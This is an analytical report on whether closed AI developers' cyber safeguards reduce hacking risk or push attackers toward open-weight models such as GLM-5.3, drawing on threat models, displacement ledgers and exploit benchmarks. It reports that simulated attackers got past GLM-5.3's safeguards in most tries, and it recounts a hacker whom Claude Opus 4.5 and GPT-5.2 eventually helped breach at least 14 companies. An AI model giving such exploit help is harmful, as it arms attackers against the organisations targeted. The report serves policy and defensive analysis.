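# Does restraint in closed AI models reduce cyber-offence risk or move it to open-weight models?

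## What does restraint mean, and what would it be for risk to move?

Language models that write software can also find flaws in it, and the strongest can turn a flaw into an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break into a system. Security teams want both skills to test their own systems, and criminals want them to break into other people's. Several AI developers have responded with restraint, which here means any choice to refuse, monitor, limit, delay or withhold a dangerous capability that their model already has. Other developers publish models that anyone can download, and those models have trailed the restrained ones by months. AI companies, government testers and security researchers disagree about whether restraint prevents attacks, delays them, or moves them to a different model.

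The law requires little of this restraint. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and describe most risk management as voluntary. One company may therefore do minimal evaluation and publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*.

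### Closed and open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds to any input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers. Customers send requests over the internet, and the developer's computers run the model and return the answers. Because every request passes through these computers, the developer can read requests, block some of them, close accounts, quickly improve the safeguards or switch the model off. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) report in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that in June 2026 Anthropic, an American company, disabled two of its Claude models for all customers to comply with a US export-control directive.

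An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Özcan and colleagues prefer this term to "open source" because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and much of the code. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests both closed and open-weight models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that developers can't monitor use, ban users or withdraw a model once a copy is on a private machine, because they no longer control access to it. Refusals learned in training remain in the downloaded model, but AISI considers them often easy to reverse.

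Once others have downloaded a model's weights, its developer permanently loses the ability to restrain those copies. On Hugging Face, the site where developers publish most open models, the page for *GLM-5.3*, a model by the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), shows about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one team may fetch the same files many times. Z.ai cannot recall any of the copies, but it can still restrain the version it hosts and sells itself.

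Honest users benefit from the same permanence, because they can build on a model that no provider can alter or retire. They can also keep their data in-house. The payments company Revolut had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3 on its own servers, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*.

### From refusal to withholding

The lightest form of restraint is refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests but doesn't limit who can use it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks when AISI tested it in 2026, but AISI says safeguards largely did not impede its tests of recent open-weight models.

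Classifiers are separate programs that read requests and answers and stop the ones that look dangerous. Developers combine them with monitoring and with bans on accounts that misuse the service. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 would have systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Screening is difficult because a programmer fixing a bug and an attacker looking for one may ask for much the same thing. Safeguards also vary in quality. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simulated attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They wrote this for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so the comparison needs to be repeated independently.

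Under trusted access, a developer vets its users and gives those it approves a model with fewer cyber restrictions. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has one tier for defenders, Daybreak Blue, and another, Daybreak Red, for authorised offensive work such as penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to try to break into its systems. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November 2026 and promised it to the rest of that tier within weeks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, so trusted access still involves limits. Anthropic similarly sells Claude Fable 5 to the public but gives only vetted organisations access to Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards removed.

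In a staged release, some people get the model before everyone else does. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks of further testing, while giving selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the standing registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic.

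Withholding a model is the strongest form of restraint. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it off the market. Even this was partial, because Anthropic gave the model to selected partners for defensive work under the name Project Glasswing. Developers also combine forms of restraint, and a single model can have refusal training, classifiers and a vetted tier.

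### Marginal risk

How much a refusal matters depends on what the refused person can do next. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) gave the debate its measure of this, marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what available substitutes already allow. A substitute is another model or tool good enough for the same harmful task. To apply their framework, an analyst identifies a specific threat, assesses how much of the risk exists without the model and how well current defences handle it, and only then assesses what the model adds. They designed the framework for open models, and judged that there was too little research at the time to determine the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks.

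The same subtraction works for closed models. Riegler and colleagues describe Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. A jailbreak scores from 0 to 4, depending on how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easily others could discover it. It scores zero if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result in reasonable time, without extra expert help and in an equivalent harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a work loop). A jailbreak that scored high in April could therefore score zero by September, without any change to the closed model, because a downloadable model had caught up.

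Marginal risk is the right quantity for judging one developer's decision, but that example also shows why it is a poor guide to total risk. Total risk is the expected harm from AI-assisted misuse, summed over all actors and all models in a stated period, and it can rise while every marginal risk stays small. If ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly better than the last, each can truthfully claim to have added little, yet attackers will be much better equipped after the tenth release than they were at the start.

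### What can happen to a blocked attack

Imagine an extortion gang that asks a closed model for an exploit against a hospital's software and meets a refusal.

If the gang has no adequate substitute and gives up, the restraint has removed the risk. People usually mean this when they say that safeguards work.

The gang may instead wait for an open-weight model that can do the job. This delays the risk, and the length of the delay depends on the capability lag, the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. AISI put the lag at four to seven months for recent models, and Barry puts it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The defender window is the period in which selected defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have. The delay can save the hospital only if someone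 finds the flaw in that period and the hospital installs the fix.

The gang may instead switch to another model the same afternoon and carry out the attack anyway, which is displacement. The developer that refused can't tell whether this happened, because its records show one blocked request whether the gang gave up or went elsewhere. A count of blocked requests is therefore not evidence about total risk unless somebody also looks at what happened outside the service.

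Restraint can also make matters worse. The hospital's own security contractor may have asked the same model the same question and been refused, or may have failed to get onto the vetted list. If the flaw then stays open and the gang has a substitute, restraint has deprived the defender of a tool without hindering the attacker.

These outcomes can occur together for different people. A novice may give up, a professional may switch to an open-weight model, and a well-connected bank may patch early when a small clinic does not. Anyone estimating the effect of restraint on total risk has to specify whose attacks they are counting and over how many months.

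### Who defends restraint, and who disputes it

Anthropic argues that restraint gives defenders time. Fasano and colleagues write that the company expected the abilities of Mythos Preview to spread to many other models, and limited the release to give trusted defenders a head start. They add that comparable models have now arrived. AISI makes a similar argument, calling the lag between closed and open models a preparation time for defenders. Both claim only that restraint at one company delays criminals' access to the capability, not that it prevents it permanently. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells closed models, and a cheap downloadable rival threatens that business. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, also notes that the company is considering a stock-market listing. AISI's agreement counts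 for more because it is a government body with no model to sell.

Riegler and colleagues think that restricting a model does not address capability that exists elsewhere, though they still call restriction "necessary but not sufficient". They attribute hacking ability to the whole system of model, harness and test. They planted nine weaknesses in a piece of software and had a model of only 1.2 billion parameters look for them. The model recovered all nine inside a pipeline with hand-built components. Without those components it recovered none that a crash could confirm, though it named the right line of code for two. Withholding a frontier model from the public does not stop pipelines like this one. But the experiment used a single target, and the result depended heavily on components that someone with expertise had to write, so an attacker without that expertise may lose a good deal when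 a strong model refuses. The team works at Norwegian research institutes and universities and has no evident commercial stake. Others go further. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe locates the danger in open-weight models that criminals run privately. A commentary in Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should put the effort into tighter security instead.

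Z.ai objects that restraint deprives defenders of tools. When it launched GLM-5.3, it argued that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model providers should not control them. Some customers of the closed providers have a similar complaint. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers feel the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Z.ai's commercial interest is at least as plain as Anthropic's. Free weights brought it attention while it charged for subscriptions, and by late June its shares had risen more than 2,000% from their January listing, according to KrASIA. It has also moved away from its argument by delaying the weights of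 GLM-5.3, announcing its own trusted-access programme, and launching its next flagship, GLM-5.4, without weights. Xataka suspects that safety is the official reason and that the real aim is to charge for access.

### Timeline, April to November 2026

GLM-5.3's weights came out on 28 August 2026, two weeks after the model was announced, though accounts often treat the two events as one. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), from a German AI news site, gives that date for the weights' appearance on Hugging Face. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), from a Chinese outlet and dated 29 August, says the company announced the release of the weights the previous evening.

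- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, withholds it from general release and opens Project Glasswing.
- 16 June: Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 with open weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later judges it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).
- June: Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide under the export-control directive, an opening for Chinese rivals in the view of SCMP's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. Washington lifts the directive on 30 June.
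- End of July: the announced date for the weights of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. By 29 August IT之家 ranks it level with GLM-5.3 at the top of the open models.
- 14 August: Z.ai presents GLM-5.3 and holds back the weights.
- 17 August: Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publishes a warning about open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills.
- 28 August: Z.ai publishes the GLM-5.3 weights. The licence requires a security review from companies with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service.
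- 17 September: CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities.
- 29 September: Anthropic publishes its own analysis of GLM-5.3.
- Late October: a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures acquires the name "Black October". On the 30th Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsiders his position.
- 5 November: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers.
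- Autumn: Z.ai launches GLM-5.4 for subscribers only. It promises the weights once it has finished strengthening the model's safeguards, and gives no date.

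## When does restraint lower total risk, and when does it only relocate it?

An extortion gang that can't get an exploit from a closed model can quit, wait, switch to another model or do something else. Its choice depends on its skill, money and patience, and some choices lead to far more harm than others.

### Where a refused attacker can go

Some attackers give up. This is most likely when they weren't very committed, or when the model would have done most of the work.

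Other attackers carry on without AI. Criminals broke into hospital computers long before language models could program, and a team that can write its own exploits can still attack without a model, though more slowly. Total risk covers only AI-assisted misuse, so it excludes these attacks even though hospitals still suffer them. By leaving them out, it overstates the benefit of restraint.

A third group gets what it wants from the closed model anyway. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a case that the security firm OALABS reconstructed from a hacker's working files. The man used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, even though he was careless enough to leave his full name and education history on the server he attacked from. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged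 nine, and he eventually got all his requests through. The case shows that a model can fail to refuse requests that its policy prohibits, though both models date from late 2025, so these counts don't measure the safeguards on later ones.

An attacker can also turn to a hosted model with weaker safeguards, either another company's closed model or an open-weight model that a hosting firm runs for paying customers. The attacker then needs no hardware to run the model, but the host can still keep records and close accounts.

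A developer can't see or cut off an attack that runs on open weights on a private machine. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions without supervised alternatives push activity out of places where someone can partly audit it and into places with minimal oversight. If that is right, restraint can have a downside even if the amount of harm stays the same, because the developer loses the chance to stop an attack in progress. Gomes is mainly concerned with limits on open-weight models and with countries that can't train their own, and the evidence is indirect. It includes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past export controls, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people get around restrictions on AI, but neither shows a hacker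 switching to another model after being refused.

### States, criminal groups and opportunists

In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorted attackers into three tiers. The top tier consists of highly capable states, with strong skills in both AI and hacking and plenty of resources. The middle tier has hacking skill but some limits on resources, and consists of organised crime groups, less capable state actors, and companies that sell to states. The bottom tier consists of novices, such as less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, and hacktivists, who attack for a political cause.

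A refusal matters least to a capable state, which can build its own model, steal one or adapt a foreign one. In May 2025 the NCSC judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that in the near term only such states could use the full potential of AI in advanced operations, and that most other groups would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. That was 11 months before Claude Mythos Preview, so the ranking of actors by capability is probably more reliable than the implied size of the gaps between them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise concludes that the risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and adapting these models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

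An organised gang runs as a business, so it will switch to an open-weight model if doing so is more profitable. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), on the economics of finding software flaws, points out that users of open weights avoid the provider's fees but must pay for computing, engineering, maintenance and checking results. A cheap model that reports many doubtful flaws can save money on the search but lose those savings on the checking. The analysis is about defenders' budgets, but a gang faces the same kinds of costs.

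A refusal is more likely to stop an opportunist than a highly motivated attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers. This protection depends on novices not getting help from skilled attackers, but the NCSC thought it highly likely that skilled criminals would work on getting around safeguards and then sell AI tools to novices "as a service". A novice who could never set up a large model might still be able to rent one.

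Three tiers are a coarse description of attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes that developers specify six attributes of the attacker they have in mind before they test a model: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Time horizon matters more here than the usual labels suggest, because a lag of a few months matters little to an intelligence service that plans over years but may matter a lot to a gang that needs income this quarter.

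### An illustrative ledger

A simple sum shows how these choices combine. For each kind of attacker, let

- h be the harm they would do with AI if the developer showed no restraint,
- k be the share who still reach the closed model despite the restraint,
- s be the share of the rest who switch to a substitute, and
- c be the substitute's effectiveness relative to the closed model.

The harm that remains is then

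**sum over all actors of h × [k + (1 − k) × s × c]**

The figures that follow are invented, because nobody has measured k, s or c for real attackers.

Suppose that 10% of attackers still get help from the closed model, that 70% of the others switch to an open-weight model, and that this substitute is 60% as effective (c = 0.6). The attackers who still use the closed model account for 10% of the original harm, and those who switch account for 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 38%. Restraint therefore leaves 48% of the harm in place and prevents 52%. If a better open-weight model then raised c to 0.95 and nothing else changed, the remaining harm would rise to 70%, and the same safeguards would prevent only 30%.

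Displacement is complete only if everyone who fails to reach the closed model switches to a substitute (s = 1) and the substitute is just as good (c = 1). Anyone who claims that restraint achieves nothing must assume both. It is also a mistake to count every blocked request as a prevented attack, because that assumes nobody switches (s = 0). In the example, this would put the remaining harm at 10%.

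Strengthening the closed model's safeguards also prevents less harm as substitutes improve. Reducing k from 10% to zero would lower the remaining harm from 48% to 42% with the weaker substitute, but only from 70% to about 67% with the stronger one.

The table splits 100 units of harm among three kinds of attacker, again with invented figures.

| Actor | h | k | s | c | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
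| Capable states | 30 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 26.5 |
| Organised criminals | 50 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 30.2 |
| Opportunists | 20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 3.9 |
| All | 100 | | | | 60.6 |

Restraint prevents about four-fifths of the damage opportunists would have done, but very little of the damage states would do. The total that remains therefore depends heavily on whose attacks do the most damage. If states account for 75 of the 100 units, criminals for 20 and opportunists for 5, then 79 units remain. If the split is 10, 30 and 60, about 39 remain, even though each group behaves the same way in both cases.

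People who worry about different targets will choose different weights. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a lecture by Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, who said the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026. The agency believed about 75% of them had links to states. Someone mainly concerned about the power grid might therefore give states more weight, but that would be a poor choice for someone concerned about extortion of small firms. In either case, a count of incidents doesn't measure harm.

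Of the four quantities, c is the hardest to estimate. It isn't the ratio of two test scores, because a model may score 90% as high as its rival on a benchmark and still fail at the one step an attack needs, or succeed at every step but take a skilled operator three times as long. It also varies by task, so no single value of c applies to all "hacking".

The calculation so far leaves out D, the harm that may result if restraint keeps defenders from finding and fixing flaws. Restraint lowers total risk only if D is smaller than the harm restraint prevents. D would have to stay below 52% of the original harm in the first example and below 30% in the second. If displacement is complete, restraint prevents no harm, so any loss of access for defenders makes it harmful on balance. Trusted access can reduce D, but only for defenders who are given it.

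### What crime prevention shows about displacement

Criminologists have argued for decades about a version of this question. Situational crime prevention means making a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, for instance by securing a building or taking away a tool that offenders use. Critics object that offenders simply go elsewhere.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, examined 102 evaluations of such projects and concluded that displacement was "the exception rather than the rule". According to the abstract of the review's 2017 book version, the evaluations contained 574 observations, meaning separate checks for a side effect. Displacement appeared in 26% of them. Diffusion of benefit, in which crime also falls in places or at times that the project didn't target, appeared in 27%. In the 13 studies that allowed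 a comparison, the amount of crime that moved to other places tended to be smaller than the amount the project prevented. Later systematic reviews, including one of interventions across larger areas, also found displacement uncommon.

The 26% figure is the share of checks that found signs of displacement, not the share of offenders who moved, so it would be a mistake to use it as s in the ledger. The evidence behind it is also weaker than it looks. According to a guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, many of the studies had designs too weak for a confident answer, and most couldn't compare the displacement with the gain. The guide recommends treating the numbers only as a general indication.

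The research shows that displacement can't be assumed. Offenders know certain streets and methods. Switching to others takes effort and exposes them to risks they can't judge, so some decide it isn't worth it. An opportunist refused by a closed model may well give up in the same way.

However, there are several reasons to expect more displacement with software. A burglar who gives up on one street has to find another that suits him, whereas a downloaded model works the same way everywhere. One skilled person can also adapt an open-weight model and share it with any number of others, which a burglar can't do with a new target. Open-weight models also become more capable every few months, while streets don't keep getting easier to burgle. Finally, switching models is a change of tool, which criminologists have studied much less than crime moving to nearby places.

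Police action against criminal software services is a closer comparison, since the offenders there are buying software too. Uren reviews Operation Endgame, an international police campaign that has been shutting down such services since 2024. Bumblebee, a program that installs other malicious software, was back within about five months of a takedown in May 2024. SystemBC returned within three months and DanaBot within six. Customers of other disrupted services moved to one called Rhadamanthys until the police took that down as well. This is displacement, but the security company Proofpoint found that the customers had to spend time and effort rebuilding their attacks around new tools, and that sellers became more suspicious about whom they dealt with. In the ledger's terms, s was high and c was below 1, at least for a while. These cases still differ from open weights because the police could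 seize the servers again, as they did with Bumblebee in 2025, whereas nobody can seize a model that is already on thousands of private machines.

### Commey's model: whom does restraint delay?

The ledger leaves out timing, so it doesn't distinguish a gang that switches models the same afternoon from one that waits a year, and it records the harm to defenders as a single amount. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models attackers and defenders who are both waiting for a substitute. Its central claim is that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a comparable capability, and these may be the defenders.

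In the model a developer already has a dangerous and useful AI system and chooses among four policies:

- controlled access, in which the developer hosts the model or limits who may use it;
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model at once and everybody else gets it later;
- open weights with default safeguards, released immediately;
- open weights with minimal restrictions, released immediately.

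Three groups respond to the developer's decision about who can access the model. Sophisticated attackers can pursue substitutes if the developer withholds it. Opportunistic attackers mostly can't, but their number grows as public access gets easier. The third group is distributed defenders, the many independent software maintainers and organisations that protect their own systems.

Commey assumes that under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute, with a chance of getting one that stays constant over time. If attackers get one at a rate of a per year and defenders at a rate of d, their average waits are 1/a and 1/d years. Each rate combines several routes, including theft, leaks, independent development and foreign releases, whose rates add up if the routes are independent. In the baseline, a is 0.95 and d is 0.70, so attackers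 wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

Proposition 1 compares how long each group has the capability under restriction, with later years counting for less. If r is the yearly discount rate, the attackers' discounted time with the capability is a / [r(a + r)], and the defenders' is the same expression with d in place of a. The expression increases with a, so restriction gives attackers more time than defenders exactly when a is greater than d. With the baseline r of 0.35, attackers get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90. An immediate release would give each group 2.86, so restriction takes 0.77 discounted years from attackers and 0.95 from defenders.

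Proposition 2 concerns how much an immediate release would add for each group by a given date. A group that would probably have a substitute by then gains little. Attackers' expected gain after t years is q × e^(−at), where q is how useful the capability is to them. The formula for defenders is the same, but with d in place of a and their own value of q. If the capability is equally useful to both groups, the baseline rates give a gain after one year of 0.39 for attackers and 0.50 for defenders, on a scale where 1 is the full capability.

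Commey also works through cases in which release helps attackers more than defenders. If attackers are slow to find substitutes (a = 0.2) and defenders are quick (d = 1.5), release adds about 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders. Even if attackers are quicker, they can still gain more when the capability is five times as useful to them as to defenders. Opportunists have almost no substitutes, so they gain nearly the full capability from a release. This is the best argument for restraint in the model, because it doesn't depend on slowing down state attackers.

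Proposition 3 turns the comparison into a threshold. It uses a simplified version of the model in which harm rises in proportion to capability. As attackers find substitutes faster, restriction prevents less, so the case for release improves. If there is a tipping point, it lies at

**a\* = r × θ / (1 − θ)**

θ measures how much worse release would be than control if attackers could never find a substitute, as a fraction of the harm they would do with permanent access. With r at 0.35, a θ of 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.35, and release becomes the better policy once attackers' average wait falls below about 2.9 years. With θ at 0.8, the wait has to fall below about eight and a half months. If θ is outside 0 to 1, there is no threshold, and the same policy is better however quickly attackers find substitutes. That policy is control if there is enough opportunistic misuse or enough harm from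 being unable to recall the weights, and release if the benefits of openness are large enough.

Under Proposition 4, the threshold falls as each defender who joins after a release adds more protection for the others, provided that the release brings in enough defenders to outweigh the friction that default safeguards add to honest work. The baseline meets this condition easily, but only because it assumes that open weights reach more than five times as many defenders as controlled access does. A further result is that safeguards that skilled users can remove are still worth having if the opportunistic misuse they deter, plus any other advantage of the safeguarded release, outweighs the friction and the lost benefits.

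If a state already has an adequate substitute, restricting one more model doesn't change what that state can do, and it may deprive defenders of a tool. Displacement is complete for that state, but not necessarily for other actors. Commey concludes that control is then justified only by the other misuse and the lasting losses it avoids.

### When a defender window is worth having

In Proposition 5 a defender window succeeds if the selected defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Write m for the rate at which defenders deploy and w for the length of the window in years. The probability of success is

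**m / (m + a) × (1 − e^(−(m + a)w))**

Commey's example sets m at 0.5 and a at 4, so defenders need two years on average to deploy and attackers need three months to find a substitute. A one-year window then has about an 11% chance of success. Lengthening the window barely helps, since even an endless one would succeed only one time in nine. With the baseline values, m at 2.5 and a at 0.95, the same formula gives a one-year window about a 70% chance. A developer that announces a twelve-month head start therefore reveals very little unless it can also show how quickly its partners turn access into installed fixes.

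The formula describes one representative deployment, so it doesn't measure how many systems are protected. In the full model, Commey treats the reach of the selected defenders as a separate input.

### Which policy comes out best?

The full comparison no longer assumes that harm is proportional to attackers' advantage, so a large advantage does disproportionately more damage. At the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranks first, slightly ahead of safeguarded open weights. Controlled access ranks third and minimally restricted weights rank last. Commey advises against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because the longest window allowed in the model was two years.

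Commey then varied 13 inputs across 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights were the best policy in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of cases in the quarter of the range where attackers substituted most slowly, and in 12.9% in the quarter where they substituted fastest. Opportunistic misuse made a bigger difference, with controlled access best in 2.5% of cases where such misuse was lowest and 38.2% where it was highest.

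The 43.6% is a share of the points on a grid that Commey drew, not the chance that open release is right, and it changes when the grid does. Controlled access comes out best in 7.7% of the combinations when the input ranges are narrower and in 32.3% when they are wider, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Commey warns that the ranges illustrate competing mechanisms and "are not estimated from data". Nobody has measured the time attackers need to get an adequate substitute, the time defenders need, or the harm from attackers whom only an easy public release would enable. Nor has anyone measured how often hosted models block legitimate defensive work, as they did when Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026.

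The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently of each other, which is a structural weakness for this debate. When a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a strong AI model, both sides can download it on the same day, and they then differ only in how soon they can put it to use. Commey explores such delays for the developer's own release, and finds that immediate safeguarded release beats the defender-first window only if defenders get the AI model working sooner than sophisticated attackers do. Hardware alone can determine who gets it working first. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, which a small hospital doesn't have.

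### What if attackers have no substitute?

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, start from the opposite assumption and get a result much more favourable to delay. In their game, a laboratory first decides when an attacker and a defender each get its new model. The two then race over each software flaw in weekly rounds. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a fix, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working exploit, or work backwards from a published fix.

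Giving both sides a better model doesn't help the defender, because the attacker's path is shorter. In the game, the attack frequency is 0.27 when both have GPT-4o and 0.34 when both have Claude Mythos Preview. Withholding the new model from everyone keeps both sides on the older generation, so it gives the defender no advantage either. The defender benefits from getting the new model before the attacker does. For Mythos Preview, the laboratory's best policy is to give defenders access 24 weeks before attackers, which lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27.

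These numbers are no firmer than Commey's. Landolt and colleagues had five simulated experts, all GPT-5.1 with different instructions, estimate each side's success rates from benchmark results. More importantly for displacement, the attacker in the game stays a generation behind until the laboratory releases the model. The game has no rival developer and no model to download, so in Commey's terms *a* is zero throughout the window.

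The two models differ less in practice than this suggests. The 24-week head start that Landolt and colleagues recommend is about five and a half months, which falls within the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured between closed and open-weight models. If an open-weight equivalent of a new closed model takes that long to appear, giving defenders early access to the closed model could provide most or all of that head start. Restricting access for a full year would add much less, because attackers able to run the open-weight model could by then have had it for five months or more.

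## How far do open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking?

In its first published estimate, in July 2026, AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. These figures come from tests that compare open-weight models with older closed ones, and nobody has timed how long real attackers wait for a substitute. Two stronger open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, appeared soon after the July estimate. GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld in April, at turning known flaws into exploits, but by then the best closed models had improved again.

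### How testers measure the lag

AISI measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the closed model with the closest score and subtracting its release date from the open-weight model's. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on one set of tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so its lag on those tasks is four months. If an open-weight model scores between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came out three months apart, the tester has to pick one, and the choice changes the measured lag by three months.

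CAISI combines several benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model from the same results. On this scale, a gain of Δ points changes the odds of solving a task as follows:

**new odds = old odds × 10^(Δ/400)**

A gain of 400 points therefore multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. That would raise a success rate of 50% to about 91%, and a rate of 1% to about 9%. CAISI plots these scores against release dates, so a reader can see when American models were at the level a Chinese model has just reached.

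The lag also depends on which dates are compared. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but didn't release the weights until almost five months after Anthropic's announcement. An attacker who wants a private copy has to wait for the weights, so the longer figure is better for judging restraint.

### The main tests

Each of AISI's narrow tasks tests a particular skill, such as finding a flaw, working out what a program does without its source code, or breaking weak encryption. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks to compare new models with old ones. It rates 18 of the 70 as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. A model gets five attempts at each task, with up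 to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

"The Last Ones" is a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. It has about 20 machines in four sub-networks, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and must plan and carry out the rest of the attack by itself, using at most 100 million tokens. Nobody defends the network, and the test doesn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm in a real company.

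ExploitBench, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. The model can earn up to 16 flags per flaw. The easiest are for reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, and the hardest is for arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like on the target. Because the patch reveals where the flaw is, ExploitBench measures skill at building exploits much more than skill at finding flaws.

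Testers score ExploitBench in two ways, with very different results. CAISI reports the percentage of all available flags, which gives credit for partial progress, and Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on that measure. Anthropic counted only complete exploits, which the same model achieved in about 14% of attempts.

The distinction between finding a flaw and completing an exploit was central to Anthropic's decision in April. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Mythos Preview could find complex flaws, but that Anthropic worried most about its ability to turn them into the building blocks of an exploit and combine these into a complete attack. Many tests at the time couldn't show how large this advance was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* says that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on many of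 the benchmarks first used to compare them, which hid a large difference in exploit-building. Two new benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, revealed that difference. An open-weight model can likewise appear to match the best closed models if the test is too easy for all of them.

### Short tasks

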